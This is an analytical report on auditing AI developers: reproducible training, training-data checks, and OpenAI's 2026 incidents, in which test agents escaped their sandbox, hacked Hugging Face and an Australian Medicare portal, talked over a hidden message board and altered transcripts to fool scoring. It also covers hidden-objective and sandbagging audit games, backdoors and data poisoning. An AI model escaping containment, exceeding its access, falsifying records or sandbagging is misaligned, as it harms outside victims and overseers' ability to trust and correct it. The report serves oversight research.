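Even a complete audit would not show whether the data is harmless. The paper claims that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present", but knowing which documents went into a model does not tell an auditor what the model learned from them. Gensyn took its data from four public collections and added only three filters of its own, which removed less educational web pages, unsuitable code files and empty documents. None of the three screened for personal information or opt-outs. OPEN-1B offers the best proof of what its developer trained on, but the Apertus team took more care over whether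 it should use the material in the first place.

The audit is also limited to pretraining. A company that turned OPEN-1B into a chatbot would train it further, and would have to make that stage repeatable as well for an audit to cover it.

### Whether the method could reach the frontier

Gensyn used 48 H100 GPUs for 29.5 days, including interruptions, or about 34,000 GPU-hours. The paper gives no price, but at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour the run would cost roughly $100,000. An ordinary version of the training software ran about five times as fast as Gensyn's on the same machines, and nearly seven times as fast when the time Gensyn's version spent calculating hashes is included.

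Gensyn had already reduced this penalty by storing many of the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text. It could also afford to train on only a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for a model of similar size, so OPEN-1B scores lower on most tests.

Replaying every step of a frontier model's training would take far more computation than replaying OPEN-1B's, because the work grows in proportion to the computation used in training. By the usual estimate, training OPEN-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ calculations. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is about 1,500 times as high, and its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 17,000 times as high.

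Memory is another obstacle. At the precision Gensyn used, the weights and the optimiser's records take up about 10 bytes per parameter. That is 16 gigabytes for OPEN-1B, which a good home computer can hold. For a model the size of Kimi K3, it would be about 28 terabytes. Volunteers could not audit a model that large, which would leave the work to the few organisations with their own data centres.

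The slowdown is probably the harder commercial problem. A developer that now spends $100 million on a training run would not willingly spend $500 million to make it repeatable. Some of the slowdown should be avoidable, since Gensyn expects to calculate the hashes much faster in future. But Gensyn's cluster had a slow network, which held back the ordinary software more than Gensyn's own, so the slowdown might be worse in a modern data centre. Zingg and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet efficient enough for frontier models. That seems right, though a regulator could already ask for it in small models that do sensitive work.

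Specialised chips may let outsiders verify a training run without the expense of repeating it. In attested training, the developer runs the training code inside a protected part of the processor, which signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Outsiders can check the signature, but they have to trust the chip's manufacturer. So far, researchers have shown the method only on small models and on fine-tuning.

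### What outsiders can find in the data

Most checks on training data don't require an exact replay. The next table compares what an outsider can learn from the weights alone with what the data adds.

| Question | With the weights alone | With the training data as well |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use a particular book? | Only if the model memorised enough of it | A text search can find it, and often shows which collection it came from |
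| Does the data contain someone's personal details? | Sometimes, if the model repeats them | A search can find names, addresses and phone numbers |
| Had the model already seen the test questions? | Suspiciously high scores are a hint | A search can find the questions and their answers |
| Where did a behaviour come from? | Researchers can trace the computations behind it, but not the documents | Researchers can find likely documents and retrain without them |

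Searching the training data for test questions is particularly useful because Wan and colleagues found that no company in their index adequately disclosed this overlap. A search easily finds exact copies but can miss reworded or translated questions.

Ai2 says independent researchers have used its releases to find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of a model's reasoning and the reuse of human writing. Ai2 has an interest in advertising these successes, but they are a good answer to the objection that training data is too vast for anyone to learn from.

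The best-known discovery of this kind concerned LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned images that the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material. He identified more than 3,000 suspected cases, partly by comparing images from the dataset with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in 2024.

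Thiel could do this only because LAION had published its list. A closed developer that collected images from the same websites might well have had the same material, and no outsider would have known. Publication can also cause harm, since anyone who searched the list could learn where to find illegal images. Withdrawing the list did not change the models that developers had already trained.

LAION published links rather than the data itself, as many developers do to save storage and avoid redistributing other people's work. A fixed copy is much better for an audit, because pages disappear and whoever controls a web address can replace its content. Zingg and colleagues note that attackers can exploit this by putting poisoned content at a listed address.

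If a regulator finds a pirated book in the published data, that is strong evidence that the developer used it, because a developer has no reason to invent an embarrassing source. If the regulator finds nothing, the developer might still have used other data that it didn't publish. Only a training run that outsiders can repeat exactly, as with OPEN-1B, or one with a trustworthy signed record, can rule that out.

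### Legal and security costs

Publishing training data makes a developer easier to sue, because rights holders can search the data for their works and use what they find as evidence in court. With a closed model, they have to extract passages from the model, as Ahmed and colleagues did with Harry Potter, or persuade a judge to order the developer to hand over its records. Zingg and colleagues say the legal position is still unclear and that this uncertainty has already led developers to publish less.

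This rewards secrecy, because if two developers use the same books, the one that admits it takes the greater legal risk. Lawmakers could correct this by giving regulators confidential access to closed developers' training data, so that secrecy no longer protected them from investigation. That access would help authors bring private lawsuits only if the regulator could tell them what it had found.

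The risk can extend to users. A government department that adopts an open-data model draws attention to the model, and if a court ordered the developer to withdraw it, the department might lose support or face claims itself.

Publishing training data also limits what a developer can train on. Owners of valuable private collections seldom agree to let a developer publish them, and people who wrote or rated example answers may not have consented to publication. Some developers compromise by publishing most of their data, as Nvidia did with Nemotron 3 because it lacks the right to redistribute the rest. This is commercially reasonable, but the withheld data is what a regulator would want to check for copyright problems.

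Published training data can also help attackers. Models are often easier to manipulate in languages that make up only a small part of their training data, probably because they can interpret a request in those languages without detecting that it is harmful. Anyone with the data can measure each language's share and choose one with a small share. An attacker who can also read the filtering code can write poisoned pages that will pass the filter and enter a later model's training data.

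These risks are smaller than those of publishing the weights, which already let an attacker remove a model's refusals. Zingg and colleagues agree that the weights help attackers most, and call for research to measure how much the data and code add. Until someone measures this, security is a weak reason for a developer that has published its weights to withhold its data.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that still works after a developer publishes a model's weights, because the model never learned the material. An outsider can confirm that the developer removed it only by examining the data or the filter.

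### The argument over full transparency

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (October 2026) rejects the common belief that openness makes AI models trustworthy in the way it does software, although its four authors work at ETH Zurich, one of the universities behind Apertus.

Users of open-source software can rebuild a program from its published code and compare the result bit by bit with the distributed copy. They can also read the code to find out what it does. Zingg and colleagues argue that neither check works well for a language model. Retraining one is expensive and gives different weights. Neither the data nor the weights show clearly how the model will behave, and quick repairs often hide a flaw without removing it. A dishonest developer could also plant a backdoor in the published data. The backdoor would be very hard to find, and if someone found it, the developer could claim to have collected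 the poisoned page from the web by accident.

They also point out that the people harmed by a flawed model often never use it, and cannot protect themselves by installing a safer version.

People who download Apertus 1.5 from its official page must accept a usage policy, and Xu and colleagues say this registration lets the Apertus team reach them with updates. This will help responsible users, but the licence lets people pass the model on, and the team cannot make anyone install a new version.

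James Landay of Stanford HAI had taken the opposite view in August, arguing that full openness lets people decide whether to trust a model. He thinks universities should build leading models themselves and publish work that others can check, because they can plan beyond the next product and don't need every project to earn money. Apertus is close to what he describes.

Zingg and colleagues have the better argument about trust for most open-data models. They accept that Gensyn's method works for a model with about a billion parameters, so their objection may weaken as the method improves.

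Besides deciding whether to trust the developer, a regulator may want to know whether a model was trained on stolen books, private medical details or the answers to its own safety tests. It can already find proof of any of these in published data, without repeating the training run exactly. The paper mentions several such checks but gives them little weight because it focuses mainly on hidden backdoors and attacks.

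Zingg and colleagues also consider a country that requires an auditor to approve every model. A closed developer could satisfy such a rule by showing its data to the auditor in confidence. They warn that, like the public, the auditor might inspect data and code that the developer had not used. One inexpensive precaution they discuss is for the developer to publish a hash of its dataset before training starts, and to use a public source of random numbers to choose which parts of the data to train on and in what order. The developer could not then swap the dataset for a cleaner one without detection, though the auditor would still have no proof that the model had been trained on the hashed dataset.

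## OpenAI's 2026 incidents: what outsiders can learn about a closed laboratory

The last of the six questions a regulator needs to answer is what happened inside the developer. In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing got into an Australian government health portal and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI did not intend either intrusion and learned of both only afterwards. Outsiders now know a good deal about these events, but most of that information comes from OpenAI.

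### How the Hugging Face intrusion became public

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. They reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July.

OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to investigate. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

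OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents, and one more day to tell the public. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI's account of the response lists companies it contacted but no government agency.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

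- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

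The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that the public learned about the missed warnings mainly from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

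OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, was more flattering to the company. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true of the alert on 19 July, but it did not mention the earlier alerts. It also described the more capable of the models involved as "pre-release", then added a week later that this model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Early statements are bound to contain gaps, and OpenAI called its findings preliminary, but outsiders could not have filled these gaps without the company's records.

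### How Australia learned about the Medicare portal

The other intrusion happened earlier but took much longer to become public. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on Australian health spending bypassed the access controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It opened non-public files and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, wrote files to an internal server. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

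OpenAI found the incident in mid-August during a review of older training and test activity, prompted partly by the Hugging Face break-in. It notified Australia on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on Guardian and TechCrunch reports, describes how the notice was sent and handled. OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) was among the reports published on 24 September.

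| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| OpenAI knew its agents were involved | 20 July | Mid-August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| An authority knew | FBI, before OpenAI made the connection | Services Australia, 11 September; Signals Directorate, 15 September |
| The public knew of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |
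| **From the start of the intrusion to OpenAI's discovery** | 9 days | About 8 weeks |
| **From OpenAI's discovery to telling the victim** | Same day | Nearly 4 weeks |
| **From the start of the intrusion to public knowledge** | 10 days | 98 days |

OpenAI told the Australian government about the intrusion 84 days after it happened. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay is hard to defend, since OpenAI had told Hugging Face about a far more complicated case within a day of making the connection. However, Hugging Face had already announced its break-in, so OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent, whereas nobody outside the company was asking about the Australian case.

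The Australian government was also slow, taking five days to pass the news from an inbox to its own cyber agency. But OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman earlier in September and says Altman did not mention the incident. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had published a notice warning Australian organisations about the risks from OpenAI's agents that the Hugging Face case revealed. One of those agents had entered an Australian government system five weeks before the notice.

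The agent also visited three other Australian government sites. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reported that, according to officials, it had used only public information there, but Asianet Newsable reported that investigators were still examining whether it had gone further. The government can settle this from its own server records, but it needs OpenAI's records to find out what the agent was instructed to do and whether other agents did the same elsewhere.

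### What outsiders found without OpenAI

Outsiders have discovered some incidents themselves, because agents leave traces on other people's systems. In late July, Hugging Face's report on the break-in mentioned that the agents had used an environment hosted by another company. The technical chief of Modal Labs, a cloud provider, then confirmed that the agents had hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The same day, OpenAI added to its statement that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services.

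In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki to exchange messages until Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned about the wiki. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six groups of outside investigators later found more than ten other websites that the agents had used in the same way.

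These discoveries are real verification because they rest on public pages and on servers that OpenAI does not control, but they are patchy. Anyone can read the messages on an old wiki, but few people would think to look there. Outsiders can find no trace of an event that stays inside the company. For example, agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers on 19 July, which the public knows only because OpenAI disclosed it.

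### What METR and Redwood were allowed to examine

OpenAI also let outsiders see some of its internal records. It invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their findings appeared as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The independent report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37 (Fortune, 2026).

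OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, what their reasoning was, whether they tried to hide their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

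The agreement left out many things a regulator would want to know. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's network, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. That last question has become the most pressing since the Medicare and wiki cases.

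Within these limits, the investigators had unusually deep access. They read, or used software to analyze, about 1,300 transcripts. Each recorded one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it acts. The investigators also had a copy of the message board the agents used to communicate, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

### How the investigators tested OpenAI's records

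Anyone who relies on a company's records runs the risk that the company left something out. METR and Redwood found a good way to check for omissions by comparing the message board with the transcripts, which were separate records of the same events.

OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts for the investigators, who then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the selected transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. With these, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and probably identified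 the agent behind six more.

The investigators originally planned to stay two days. If they had not returned, they would have worked from less than half of the evidence and missed one of their main findings. They discovered only on their third visit that agents had altered some of the transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it was not obliged to do so.

### What the investigation added

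METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

They also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored. Many had already worked out the answers, but their reasoning assumed that the scoring software would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this. OpenAI's August report also includes this explanation, but the company says the outside investigation informed it, so the two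 accounts are not independent.

The most important finding for a regulator is that in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had made the record show something other than what happened. All the cases that METR and Redwood found were small experiments, and the agents appeared to be trying to deceive the scoring software, not people. But internal logs are the main evidence of what happened inside a developer, so a regulator that obtains them would need a second record to check them against.

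The investigators also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found that between three and six had considered it, but none had done it. A company that relied on its agents to report each other would have received no warning during this incident.

### How independent the investigation was

METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Under the agreement, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information not already public. OpenAI allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. This assurance is valuable because it comes from METR, but readers cannot check it.

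METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Tax inspectors don't face this problem because companies can't refuse an inspection.

The evidence also had limits. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had made unavailable even to its own researchers, so they couldn't test how it would have behaved under other conditions. They also had to request data from OpenAI because they could not search its systems directly. OpenAI made the copy of the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough control to alter it, although METR thinks it unlikely that they did.

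There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors, and its summaries sometimes favored the agents it was reviewing. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled them deliberately. A model from another developer would have been a safer choice for at least a second reading, and a regulator running such an investigation should insist on one.

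This investigation fell well short of the audit level at which, according to Brundage and colleagues, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. It is still much better evidence than OpenAI's word alone. The completeness check exposed an incomplete selection of transcripts, so it would also have exposed a crude attempt to hide them.

### What outsiders could check about GPT-6 Astra

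The research model had no outside testing before the incident because OpenAI did not plan to release it. GPT-6 Astra, the company's next flagship, went through a more normal process. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, and that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later the company began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

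Both the "Critical" rating and the claim that Astra leads in cybersecurity are OpenAI's own judgements. As with Claude Sonnet 4.5, customers cannot repeat the system card's hacking tests on the commercial version, because it refuses such requests. The refusals are a sensible precaution, but they leave the public especially dependent on OpenAI's word about the model's most important abilities.

The UK's AI Security Institute had better access and tested Astra before release with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that in 29.2% of runs Astra, without being asked, attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they depended on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated, so no real system was at risk, but the behaviour resembles what happened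 at Hugging Face.

The institute measured this result itself, and it concerns something a company has little reason to advertise. But another laboratory could not repeat the test without OpenAI's help. The public learned the result on 28 September, 25 days after the release began, which was too late for the first customers. OpenAI and the British government may have known sooner.

Outsiders can check Astra's general abilities more easily. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% with software features that OpenAI had designed to help it manage long tasks, but 62.7% in the standard setup that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. OpenAI's claim is therefore accurate for the first setup but misleading as a comparison with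 other models, and it took an outside tester to make the difference clear.

### The promise to embed evaluators

Visits after an incident and tests shortly before a release both leave long periods when no outsider is watching. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that independent evaluators work inside the companies to fill these gaps, and he committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. The news agency ANI (2026) reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

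Both companies signed the White House accord later that month, which also provides for outside auditors but is not legally binding. These commitments do not show that any evaluator has begun work. Embedded evaluators are a promising idea because they could see problems as they develop. For example, an evaluator with access to OpenAI's security alerts could have questioned the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

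Much depends on terms the pledges leave open. An evaluator who sees only models close to release would have missed the research prototype. One who needs the company's permission to publish could know about an incident for weeks without being able to tell the victim. The most useful right would be to report directly to an authority, because the Australian government needed a warning far more than a polished report.

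### Why publishing weights would not have revealed the incidents

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in a comment included in OpenAI's July statement that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". An open-weight model helped his company investigate the break-in, but published weights would not have revealed who was responsible.

A model's weights do not record which tests the developer ran, which websites its agents visited or which alerts its staff dismissed. Even if OpenAI had published the weights of every model it released, outsiders would not have had the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack. Training data does not record a developer's conduct either. Auditors can replay every training step of OPEN-1B, but this would not show them what Gensyn's staff did with the finished model.

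With access to the prototype's weights, METR and Redwood could have rerun the model with different instructions or task difficulty and found out what made the behaviour more likely. They could not do this from transcripts alone. But publishing the weights would also have given everyone a model that had just broken into a real company. Supervised access for a few investigators would have allowed the same experiments at much lower risk.

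Moonshot, DeepSeek and other open-weight developers also train and test their models in private before publishing anything. If one of their agents broke into a government website during a test, outsiders could not learn of it from the published weights. OpenAI's record looks worse than theirs partly because OpenAI has disclosed more and reporters have investigated it more. Anthropic has reported similar incidents, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. When a developer has no known incidents, a regulator cannot tell from its released model whether the developer was careful, was lucky or did not disclose what happened.

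Testing that begins only when a company wants to release a model can miss dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI's prototype was dangerous while only a small number of its employees could use it. A rule that applies to internal use, or to training and testing, would have covered it.

### Confidential access and who controls it

Closed developers can argue that confidential access reveals more than publication could, and the METR investigation supports this argument. No open-weight release includes over a thousand transcripts of agents attacking another company, with the agents' reasoning intact. Publishing such transcripts would expose trade secrets and possibly methods that other attackers could copy. Investigators bound to secrecy can read them and report what they mean. They can also talk to staff, who know things that aren't recorded in any file.

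The objection is that the developer controls outsiders' access. OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates and kept the right to remove information. Even a company that answers every question honestly can leave the public with a false impression if the questions concern only one week in July. OpenAI published its detailed report on Hugging Face some days after it found the Medicare intrusion and 15 days before it told Australia.

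An authority with legal powers could give investigators equally deep confidential access without letting the company set the terms. It could appoint the investigators, extend the period under review if the evidence led further back, and publish the findings even if the company objected. European law already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and some American states have also passed reporting laws.

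A company can report only what it has noticed, which leaves a large gap in any duty to report. OpenAI did not find the Medicare intrusion for about eight weeks, even though the evidence was in its own records, and might have taken longer without the Hugging Face case. METR wants companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and to have the most serious cases investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. A regulator could go further and require companies to search their logs at fixed intervals, with an outsider checking a random sample. The investigators' test with 100 messages suggests such a sample could be small.

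## An auditing experiment with and without access to weights and training data

METR and Redwood read more than a thousand transcripts at OpenAI but could not run the model behind most of the attack, so nobody knows what deeper access would have added. Anthropic had already tested the value of access in a more controlled experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). In March 2025 the company's researchers trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find that aim, giving three of them far more access than the fourth.

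### How Anthropic hid an aim in a model

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second AI model that scores the chatbot's answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes. Anthropic's researchers wanted a chatbot that would do this deliberately, even when doing so made its answers worse for the user, and would not disclose it.

The training had three stages, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later repeated with some changes to make a public copy:

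1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. One of these was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained it to act on most of the biases, but held a few back as a test.
3. They trained it to resist questions designed to make it reveal what it was doing.

The model also acted on the biases held back in the second stage, so it had apparently learned the general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of separate habits. An auditor might easily notice chocolate in a strange recipe, but the teams had to work out why it was there.

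### What the four teams had

Four teams had three days to examine the model and did not know what the researchers had done to it. Three teams received the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The three teams with the weights and data all found the model's hidden aim, but the fourth did not.

| Access | Closest form of release | Teams | Teams that found the aim |
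|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Closed | 1 | 0 |
| Weights only | Open-weight | 0 | – |
| Weights and training data | Open-data | 3 | 3 |

The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts meant to elicit information the model withheld, and examined its internal computations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which a person can interpret.

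This experiment is the closest thing to a direct comparison of closed and open-data access, but it is very small. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team without the weights. Auditors also differ in skill, and the experiment used a single model with a flaw the researchers had planted.

### Whether the weights or the data made the difference

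No team had the weights without the data, so the experiment cannot show how auditors of an open-weight model would have done. The successful teams' methods don't show this either, because even the evidence from inside the model depended on the training data. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the original team had trained the sparse autoencoders partly on the invented documents.

The training data was also unusually helpful because it included documents that openly described the biases, so auditors could find an explanation of the model's odd habits by searching for them. A flaw that develops by accident is unlikely to come with written explanations, so searching real training data would probably be less productive.

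Later work gives some idea of what access to the weights contributes without the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues examined their copy of the model with a standard sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. They found one feature that became active when the model showed several of its planted biases, such as using unnecessary decimal places, recommending films or telling people to vote. A single feature behind such different habits would be a valuable clue, but the researchers already knew the answer and say they are unsure whether an auditing team would have found it from this clue.

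Anthropic also gave the original puzzle to AI agents equipped with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in July 2025 that a single agent solved it in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many at once and pooled their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were "key to winning". These rates may be inflated, since Anthropic had used the same puzzle to develop the agents.

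### Auditors with the weights but no training data

The UK's AISI ran a game in 2025 that comes closer to the missing open-weight case. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. A model that sandbags on a hacking test will look safer to a regulator than it is.

One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. It trained those two to imitate a weaker model unless the input contained a password. It also gave models harmless quirks, such as frequent use of double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors, a second team, had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had trained any of the five.

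In the first phase, the auditors could question the models and examine their internal activity, but could not train them. After 160 person-hours they had classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly judged all three honest ones to be sandbagging. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, worked better than questioning, but the harmless oddities caused false alarms.

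In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full ability. But the same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

That score is worse than guessing, but it understates how useful the training was. A regulator mainly needs to know the worst a model can do, and can find out by restoring the ability, even without learning whether the model was sandbagging. If the model is closed, the regulator needs the developer's permission to do this, as it does to remove refusals. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities might be harder to restore in a model that sandbags on its own than in one with a planted password.

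### Whether black-box methods have caught up

Black-box methods have improved a lot since Anthropic's experiment. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of extracting secrets, such as a particular word or the user's gender, from models trained to keep them. The best methods did not need the weights. In one, the tester writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and lets the model finish the sentence. In another, the tester has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, because its training in secrecy may apply only when it speaks as the assistant. Methods that used the model's internal activity also helped, but less.

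In *AuditBench*, a larger comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess to it. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

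With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The tools that examined or altered internal activity did less well, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3% because it made models report faults they didn't have.

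White-box methods have since improved somewhat. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known planted behaviour, and then trained a small add-on that made each copy describe its own behaviour. When they attached the add-on to AuditBench's models, which they had not used to train it, the investigating agent succeeded 59% of the time. In steering, another white-box method, the tester alters a model's internal activity as it answers, in this case to make it more honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports high success rates with steering on the half of AuditBench's models that had learned their behaviour from documents.

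| Test | Best result without the weights | Best result with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, all models | 58% | 59% |
| AuditBench, models trained on documents | 83–87% | 83–91% |
| Public copy of Anthropic's model | 2 of the 52 biases | 16 of the 52 biases |

Black-box methods have roughly caught up on AuditBench, but not on the public copy of Anthropic's original model, where the black-box figure comes from direct questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried having the copy write the user's messages or describe itself in the third person. These two methods had produced revealing answers in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples in the original experiment, but they almost never worked on the copy. The add-on did better, although it never got the model to state the aim behind its biases.

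An intermediate level of access can also help auditors. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after its later training. On the public copy, this comparison pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. A closed developer could provide those scores for both versions without handing over the weights.

Some of the access that Cywiński and colleagues count as black-box is not usually available to customers of a closed model. For example, the tester can begin the user's message and have the model complete it. A regulator could reasonably require developers to give auditors these options, which reveal far less than the weights do.

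### What the benchmarks leave out

How well any method works depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across all tools, AuditBench's agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned the behaviour from example conversations instead of documents, and had been trained more strictly not to confess it. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for these models. Nobody knows which group is most like a frontier model with a real hidden flaw.

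*Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes the related point that a tool that works on planted behaviours may not work on ones that arise naturally. Some planted behaviours are also too faint for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models and found that only seven showed their behaviour clearly enough. Its white-box method, which fine-tunes a small part of the model, worked on all seven.

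The comparison also favours black-box methods in one respect. *Pando* (2026) notes that many such tests let auditors ask unlimited questions. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of closed models often face limits and have days rather than weeks to work.

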